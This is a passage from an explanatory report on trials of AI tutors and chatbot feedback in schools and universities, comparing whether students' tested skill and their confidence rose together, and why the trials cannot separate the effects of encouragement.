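Some smaller studies do report gains in self-efficacy. *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* summarises two that involved chatbots in mathematics and physics lessons. In one, sixth graders who received AI explanations reported higher self-efficacy and more interest, and found the lessons less mentally demanding. That may be because the explanations were clear, but a lesson can also feel easy because the student has less thinking to do. In that case, her confidence may fall when she is tested.

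Asking learners whether help was useful has the same weakness. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2025) studied 885 college students training as tutors, who took short online lessons on skills such as giving effective praise. All of them received ordinary corrections, and some could also ask for feedback from GPT-3.5. The great majority of those who rated the AI's feedback called it helpful. After adjusting for keener learners being more likely to ask for it, the researchers found that it significantly improved test scores in two of the seven lessons, by a worthwhile 0.3 or so standard deviations. Judging by the ratings alone, it would have seemed to help in all seven.

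### How often did skill and confidence rise together?

The table sorts the studies that have some measure of both skill and confidence. "Skill" means performance without the AI, compared with students who had no AI tutor or, in the study of graphs, with paper practice.

| | Skill | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Both rose** | | |
| Berlin, AI available throughout | Up 0.34 SD | Estimated score up 0.20 SD |
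| **Only skill rose** | | |
| Ninth graders learning graphs | Up about 0.5 SD | No clear difference in self-efficacy |
| **Only confidence rose** | | |
| Turkey, GPT Tutor | No clear change | Thought they did better on the exam |
| Berlin, AI available after 10 minutes | No clear change | Estimated score up 0.22 SD |
| **Neither rose** | | |
| Turkey, GPT Base | Down about 0.2 SD | No change |
| Semester-long university course | No clear change | No clear change in self-efficacy |
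| University proof course | No clear change in exams | 11 of 19 reported no change, 7 a slight rise |

The Harvard trial would belong in the first group if motivation counted as confidence. The UK and Tennessee trials showed some signs of better learning, but they can't go in the table because they have no results for confidence.

The first group contains only one result, the rise in estimated scores among Berlin students with unlimited access. That rise was marginally significant, so a stricter threshold would move the result to the second group. The other groupings are no more certain, because some of the studies, especially the one on graphs, were too small to rule out useful effects. Seven results from five studies also can't show how common each outcome is among students who use AI.

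The table shows that either skill or confidence can rise without the other. In several studies AI did not inflate confidence, and better learning did not reliably make students feel more capable. The studies measured confidence too differently to say why. The same student could give different results when estimating their score on an exam they have just taken, rating their own ability or answering an interview question.

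Students' beliefs were still partly accurate. In Turkey, students with GPT Tutor were more positive about their exam than those with GPT Base, and they scored 5 points higher. But they wrongly thought they had also outscored the students with no AI. Someone choosing between the two programs could have used students' opinions to pick the better one, but not to find out that neither improved on a textbook.

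### Why these trials can't isolate encouragement

If GPT Tutor had praised students warmly and GPT Base had not, we still couldn't tell whether the praise explained why the GPT Tutor students felt they had done so well. They also had better hints, more accurate help and much higher practice scores, and they spent about two minutes (13%) longer on the program per session, any of which could raise a student's confidence.

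In other trials, tone was also part of the intervention, which is easy to overlook. About a fifth of the changes that human tutors made to LearnLM's drafts concerned tone or personality. One tutor said that the model's frequent use of emojis came across as fake and that students noticed. The students therefore received encouragement that a person had already adjusted for them, unlike most users of an AI assistant. The Tennessee tutor combined help with mistakes with many prompts meant to engage students, and the Harvard tutor also replaced a classroom.

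The experiments with older tutoring software avoided much of this problem by changing only how a program encouraged people. Similarly, a recent trial in Taiwan changed only the choice of problems. According to The Hechinger Report, Angel Chung and colleagues gave close to 800 high school students the same AI tutor for a five-month programming course. Half worked through a fixed series of problems, from easy to hard. For the others, software chose each problem to suit how they were doing. The second group did better on the final exam, and because everyone had the same tutor, the choice of problems must have made the difference.

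Those students also spent about three more minutes on each problem, and the researchers think they learned more because of this engagement. The comparison is still fair, because the change in problems caused the extra effort. Likewise, if two groups had the same tutor and problems, and the encouraged group practised longer and then did better alone, the longer practice would be how the encouragement worked. In Turkey, students with GPT Tutor practised longer than those with GPT Base, but they also had a different tutor.
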